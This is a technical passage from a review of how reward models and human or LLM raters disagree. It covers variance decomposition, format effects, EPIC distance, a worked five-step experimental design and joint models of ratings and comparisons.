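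A conventional analysis, which compares the models' average scores sentence by sentence, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. But that result applies only to the three annotators who rated them. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three as a sample of possible annotators, none of the differences was significant, because the annotators disagreed about the models more than the models differed on average. Differences between the models accounted for 0.7% of the total variation in ratings, compared with 22.1% for differences in how high the annotators rated overall.

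The reliability of the models' average scores was only 0.34. The study would have needed 27 annotators to reach 0.8. With only three annotators, adding more sentences could not have raised reliability to that level. Removing one annotator changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of annotators and last with another.

These disagreements about models can't be mostly noise, because random errors would largely average out over 290 sentences. They look like lasting differences between raters. Sadab and Sakhawat found a likely reason for some of them. One annotator's ratings rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji and another's by 0.09, while the third's showed no clear effect. The number of emojis explained 79% of the differences between the models' average scores. When the researchers compared only outputs with the same number of emojis, the models'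 ranking changed almost completely.

For preference data, the study is more useful as a warning about small groups of raters than as an estimate of noise. Excluding variance due to the models, about a third of the variance between ratings was residual. Without repeated ratings, this residual could include both noise and stable opinions about particular outputs. With three annotators, the study also gives only a rough estimate of how much annotators vary. And since everyone used the same five-point scale, it contains no evidence about format. Having the same people also compare pairs of outputs, and judge some of them again in both formats, would have made it possible to separate noise from stable opinions and test for format effects.

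### Format as a facet in depression ratings

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) did include format as a factor, but its raters were language models. Eleven open models read 189 interviews and estimated how each participant would answer a standard questionnaire on eight depression symptoms. Lin varied the wording of the instructions, whether the model saw the whole conversation or only the participant's words, and the answer format (digits from 0 to 3, letters from A to D, or the same letters in reverse order). The table shows the main sources of variance in the total scores.

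| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model and format together | 15.8% |
| Participant | 10.5% |
| Participant and model together | 8.1% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
| Format | 5.9% |
| Participant, model and format together | 2.2% |
| Participant and format together | 1.8% |
| All other combinations | 18.0% |

The format mostly raised or lowered everyone's scores, by different amounts for different models. In the full results, all the combinations that involve the format but not the participant add up to about 26% of the variance. These shifts cancel out in a comparison of two participants scored by the same model in the same way. About 9% of the variance involves both the format and the participant, and this part can change who scores higher. It is nearly as large as the 10.5% for stable differences between participants, although it includes any random error.

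Reversing the letters changed the share of participants who screened positive by a median of 21 percentage points. When Lin had every configuration select the same number of people, so that general shifts no longer mattered, reversing the letters still changed the decision for a median of 21% of participants. Digits were also more accurate than letters when checked against the participants' own questionnaires, which provide a standard for calling the format effect a bias.

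Averaging improved the reliability of the participants' order more than that of their score levels. With one model, wording and format, reliability was 0.37 for the order and 0.11 for the level. Using all three formats raised these figures only to 0.45 and 0.14, while using all 11 models with one format raised them to 0.73 and 0.32. Only the order matters for training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

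Lin read each score from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers instead of sampling an answer. Asking again therefore gave almost the same result, and a rerun of 500 judgments changed only one screening decision. With so little noise, Lin could attribute the changes to the format without a separate noise baseline, which a study of human raters would need. The study also varied only the labels on a rating scale, and none of its raters compared two participants directly. People would probably cope with reversed letters better than these models, the largest of which had 21 billion parameters.

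A further experiment measured how much of the disagreement calibration could remove. Lin used 40 participants' questionnaires to reset each configuration's threshold for a positive screen. Disagreement between configurations on the remaining participants fell from 40% to 20%, and accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. Resetting a threshold corrects scores that are too high or too low overall, but it doesn't change the order of the participants, so it could not remove the remaining disagreement. Likewise, a developer can correct for a format that makes raters more generous by having them rate some shared reference answers, but if the format changes which answer raters prefer, the developer has to decide which format to trust.

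## Dividing the disagreement between reward models among its sources

The designs so far apply to people's judgments. Training a reward model can shrink some differences between two sets of labels and preserve others. To divide the disagreement between reward models among its sources, a researcher needs a measure of it and a series of models that differ in one more respect at each step.

### Measuring how far two reward models disagree

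The simplest measure is the share of pairs that the two models put in a different order. Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, gives the same information in another form. If there are no ties,

tau = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs ordered differently)

so a tau of 0.6 means that the models order 20% of pairs differently. Both measures ignore the size of the gaps, so a pair that both models score almost equally counts as much as one on which they clash badly.

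An ordinary correlation takes the size of the gaps between scores into account, and it doesn't change if all of one model's scores are shifted or stretched. But it can be badly misleading when a model's scores include a different constant for each prompt. Suppose one model scores three answers to prompt A as 1, 2 and 3, and three answers to prompt B as 4, 5 and 6. A second model scores the same answers as 11, 12 and 13 for prompt A, and 2, 3 and 4 for prompt B. The two models agree on every gap between answers to the same prompt, yet the correlation across all six answers is −0.78. If the researcher first subtracts each model's average score for each prompt, the correlation is 1.

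Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built a correction of this kind into a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). They designed it for agents that act in steps. EPIC first removes differences between rewards that can't affect which behavior is best. For single answers to prompts, this amounts to subtracting each prompt's average. It then converts the remaining correlation, ρ, into a distance:

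distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.32 for a correlation of 0.8, and 1 for a correlation of −1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance between two rewards limits the damage from using one in place of the other, provided the test cases cover what the trained systems do. A large distance doesn't prove there will be damage. If one reward ranks three options A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, both lead an agent to choose A, and the difference matters only if A becomes unavailable.

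EPIC also treats two reward models as identical if one model's scores are exactly double the other's. That makes sense for picking the best of several answers, but not for reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters.

### The choice of test answers

All these measures depend on which answers the two reward models score. Suppose each model's scores are the sum of a part that both share and an independent part with a variance of 1. If the answers come from both weak and strong language models, the shared part might have a variance of 9, and the correlation would be 9/10, or 0.90. If the same two reward models score answers from a single strong language model, the shared variance might be only 1, and the correlation would be 0.50.

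Gleave and colleagues recommend test cases that broadly cover what could plausibly happen. If a trained system produces some kind of answer more often than the test set contains it, their guarantee weakens by the same ratio. In one experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, lists rose from about 8% of replies to half, so a test set with the original mix would have made the guarantee about six times weaker. But *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) warns that including situations that can't occur distorts the comparison, because learned rewards for them are often arbitrary. For a chatbot, a sensible test set would include ordinary answers and answers from models already trained against each reward model, but no gibberish.

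### An experiment in five steps

In the experiment, all the reward models start from the same language model, train on the same number of labels and score the same new test answers. The researcher first trains pairs of models that differ only in their random seed, then adds one more difference with each new set of pairs. The correlations in this table are invented.

| What differs between the two models | Correlation | Source added | Share of variance | Pairs ordered differently |
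|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.95 | Training randomness | 5% | 10% |
| Also the labels, from a repeat by the same raters | 0.88 | Rater noise | 7% | 16% |
| Also the raters | 0.80 | Rater differences | 8% | 20% |
| Also the format | 0.68 | Format | 12% | 26% |
| Also the prompts and answers | 0.60 | Incomplete data | 8% | 30% |

Each source's share of the variance can be calculated from the correlations between models if each model's scores are a sum of independent contributions, one from each source, and each contribution has the same variance in every model. The correlation between two models is then the share of variance they have in common. Models that differ only in seed have 95% in common, so the seed accounts for 5%. Repeating the labeling lowers the correlation by another 0.07, so rater noise accounts for 7%. The five sources together account for 40% of the variance.

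The other 60% is common to all the models but may still be wrong. If all the raters favor long answers in both formats, that bias is part of the 60%, as is any bias from the starting language model. The 7% for noise depends on the size of the dataset, because it includes only the noise that remains after training on that many labels.

The last column, which assumes normally distributed scores, shows why a researcher shouldn't divide the share of reordered pairs in the same way. Training randomness would be assigned 10 of the 30 points, more than any other source, even though it contributes the least variance. This is because the share of reordered pairs rises fastest when two models are nearly identical, so whichever source is counted first looks large.

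An extra pair of models, with the same raters but different formats, can test whether the sources are additive. If they are, the two models should have a correlation of 1 − 0.05 − 0.07 − 0.12, or 0.76. If the correlation were 0.70 instead, the missing 0.06 would come from format effects that vary from rater to rater. In the table, this 6% is part of the 8% for rater differences, which would leave only 2% for differences that are the same in both formats. Generalizability theory treats such interactions in the same way.

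One pair of models per step is not enough. If correlations at the same step have a standard deviation of 0.04 across pairs, the difference between two single results has a standard deviation of nearly 0.06, which is about as large as most of the steps. Averaging eight independent pairs at each step would reduce that standard deviation to 0.02.

Each step except the change of format, which needs several controls of its own, has a main control:

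- For the seed, the researcher has to decide how much of the model it should affect. The ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained differed only in their final scoring layer, and training the whole model could produce more variation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which used AI feedback, compared reward models trained with five seeds and also repeated the training five times with one fixed seed. Repeats like these show how much models vary even when the seed doesn't.
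- For the repeat labeling, the earlier advice on order and timing applies, and the researcher should pool both sets of judgments by the same rule.
- For the change of raters, the researcher should divide one pool of people at random. If the two groups come from different countries, the step measures the difference between those populations.
- For the new prompts and answers, the researcher should collect a fresh sample instead of dividing an existing one. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) shows why, using AI agents instead of reward models. The choice of training data explained up to 48% of the variance in results, and the seed at most 10%. But when the researchers took subsamples from one batch instead of drawing new data, the spread of results fell by half, from 0.36 to 0.18. Complete failures, which had occurred in three of ten runs, disappeared.

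### The value of a repeat baseline

The repeat labeling is the easiest step to leave out, because it costs as much as new data and adds no new questions. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without a repeat, using another kind of label. It studies how reliably researchers can identify mathematics problems that are hard for a small language model, meaning those the model solved in at most 10% of its attempts.

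The researchers trained the model with five different seeds and compared the resulting sets of hard problems. They measured overlap as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. With 32 attempts per problem, the overlap between seeds was 0.751, which is 0.249 short of perfect agreement. Testing a single trained model twice gave an overlap of 0.798, which is 0.202 short. Repeating the measurement therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent difference between seeds.

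The number of hard problems depended more on the rule for combining the runs than on the seed. Each of the five seeds alone gave between 145 and 150 hard problems, while two ways of combining all five gave 74 and 228. This is a reason to use the same pooling rule at every step when working with preference data.

The 81% figure doesn't apply to human preferences, because the noise came from the model's varying attempts at problems with known answers. But most comparisons of reward models trained on different human data lack a baseline of this kind.

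### What else changes with the format

The format step is the hardest to interpret, because a new format can change the amount of noise, the information in each label and the loss, as well as people's opinions. These changes invalidate the simple sum, which requires each source to contribute the same variance to every model.

Suppose people hold exactly the same opinions in both formats, but ratings are noisier. Two reward models trained on repeat ratings have a correlation of 0.70, and two trained on repeat comparisons have a correlation of 0.90. Even without a format effect, the expected correlation between a ratings-trained and a comparison-trained model is

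√(0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.79

A researcher who had repeated only the comparisons would see a drop from 0.90 to 0.79 and wrongly attribute 11% of the variance to format. The experiment therefore needs to repeat the labeling in both formats, so that Spearman's correction can be applied to models instead of raters.

A researcher can separate the effect of the loss from the effect of people's answers by training a third reward model on human ratings converted into pairs. Bansal and colleagues tried this control with labels from GPT-3.5. If the third model differs from the one trained on the original ratings, the cause must be the loss or the information lost in conversion. If it differs from the one trained on comparisons, that is better evidence that people answered differently in the two formats.

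The conversion drops ties, so the researcher can remove the same pairs from the direct comparisons to make the two sets match, and report results with and without those pairs.

Converting ratings into comparisons is useful as a control, but it doesn't replace asking people to compare answers. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that converted ratings worked relatively poorly for training Bradley-Terry models. They suggest that people have different expectations when they rate answers one at a time than when they compare them. Losing ties in the conversion could also explain the result, and matching the pairs would help separate the two explanations.

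In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had people rate AI answers for toxicity on a five-point scale, then merged points to make three-point and two-point versions. They trained language models on each version with DPO. Toxicity scores fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. All three versions came from the same answers, so these differences show the effect of losing information and can't come from the number of options influencing people's opinions. However, the two-point version also left out neutral ratings, so part of the difference may come from having less data.

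### What researchers have measured with human data

No published study seems to have carried out the whole experiment with human labels. The closest is a machine translation study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They collected five-point ratings of 800 translations and comparisons of the same translations in 400 pairs, repeated a quarter of the items in each format, and trained a reward model on each kind of judgment.

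They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

| Format | Agreement with oneself | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Ratings, adjusted for each rater's use of the scale | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Comparisons | 0.51 | 0.24 |

People repeated their comparisons more consistently than their ratings, but with only 16 people rating and 14 comparing, the difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers kept only the eight most self-consistent raters, agreement between raters rose from 0.28 to 0.51, which suggests that noise caused a good part of the disagreement.

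The reward model trained on adjusted ratings matched an outside measure of translation quality better than the one trained on comparisons. That measure was the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a reference translation. The result doesn't show how often the two models agreed. The two formats also had different raters and different losses, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of format.

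Ali and colleagues come closest to the step that changes the raters. They trained separate language models on feedback from different groups among 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Models trained on women's feedback wrote slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's (by 0.035), and models trained on liberals' feedback scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' (by 0.049). These results describe the language models' answers, not the agreement between reward models. Each person rated only five answers, so the groups probably also differed in which answers they rated. Training models on two random groups of the same size would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

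Researchers, most notably Eisenstein and colleagues, have thoroughly measured only the disagreement that comes from the seed. The closest measurement for the change of format comes from the work on HelpSteer2-Preference, with the limits described earlier. There seems to be no published measurement of how far two reward models disagree when the same people label the same answers twice and each model is trained on one round of labels. Without one, no one can tell how much of the disagreement at the later steps is noise.

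### Ten public reward models

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten existing reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. They first asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. Then they asked for the greatest single thing, person or concept, and used as replies more than 7,000 topics from a website where people vote on such questions.

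On these topics, the average Kendall's tau between two reward models was 0.55, so two models typically ordered more than a fifth of the pairs differently. The average tau between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29. Five reward models put "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

This comparison shows that good public reward models aren't interchangeable, at least for unusual questions with very short answers. It can't show why they differ, because too many things vary together. The three models with 27 billion parameters were all built on Gemma, and they ranked highest of the ten. The six models built on Llama all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they ranked lower. Only the tenth, a small Gemma model, breaks this pattern.

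The researchers used a regression to try to separate the influences on agreement between reward models. The starting model, developer, size and leaderboard position each helped predict agreement on their own. When they were combined, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the effect. But a model's position is a result of its training, so adjusting for position can hide the effects of the choices that produced it. The ten models also form only 45 pairs, and since each model appears in nine of them, the pairs aren't independent observations.

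The effect of the elicitation format can't be isolated either. ArmoRM, the model that chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is among the reward models that Wang and colleagues list as trained to predict ratings. But it also had a different developer from the other nine models, so its choice may not be due to the ratings. According to the 2025 paper, poor documentation of training data makes it hard to trace a reward model's behavior to particular choices.

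Only an experiment can divide the disagreement among its sources, like the one on starting models that Christian and colleagues ran in 2026. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to largely remove the difference between their Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models, and Qwen-based models still differed from both. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examined another kind of bias and found, more reassuringly, that different starting models converged on similar patterns after preference training. The starting model's influence may therefore depend on what the researcher tests.

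### Fitting ratings and comparisons together

Another approach is to fit one statistical model to both kinds of judgment and let it estimate how the formats differ. Researchers who study image and video quality have done this for years. In a simplified version, each answer i has a quality q(i), and

rating of i = a × q(i) + b + noise

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(q(i) − q(j))))

Here a and b describe how people use the rating scale, the size of the noise describes how unreliable ratings are, and β describes how reliable comparisons are. Ratings and comparisons both help estimate the same qualities.

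The data can't determine the unit or zero point of the quality scale, so the researcher has to choose them. Doubling every quality while halving a and β, for example, leaves all the predictions unchanged. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) and *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) both set the unit so that an item one unit better than another is preferred in 75% of comparisons. The zero point can be set by making the average quality zero. The data can then determine a, b and the noise in the ratings, as long as enough of the same answers appear in both formats.

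*Modeling Preferences* (2023) combines ratings with rankings and uses the rating scale to fix the unit of quality. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and a separate parameter, θ, describes how strongly rankings follow it. If two items differ in quality by 0.1, the better one ranks higher 73% of the time when θ is 10 and 95% of the time when θ is 30.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines comparisons with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and allows each format its own accuracy. Since binary judgments can't separate noise from the size of quality differences, the data can show only how accurate the formats are relative to each other.

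In their model, judgments of one item also affect the estimates of others. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, the model estimates that A is probably better than D, although no one compared them. A later rating of B can change the estimates for all four.

These models assume that both formats measure the same quality, so a format effect can be counted as noise. Suppose raters always pick C over B in a comparison but always give B the higher rating. A model with a single quality for each answer cannot fit both patterns. It may score the two about equally, and its estimate of rater noise will be too high. To check for this, a researcher can fit a second model with separate qualities for each format and see whether it predicts new judgments better. Repeat judgments would help the researcher estimate how much of the remaining error is noise.

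A more specific test adds a term such as γ × length to the model of the ratings, where γ measures how much more length helps an answer in ratings than in comparisons. The data can determine γ if people judge answers of many lengths in both formats. But a model in which ratings favor long answers fits exactly as well as one in which comparisons favor short answers, because the predictions depend only on the difference between the formats.
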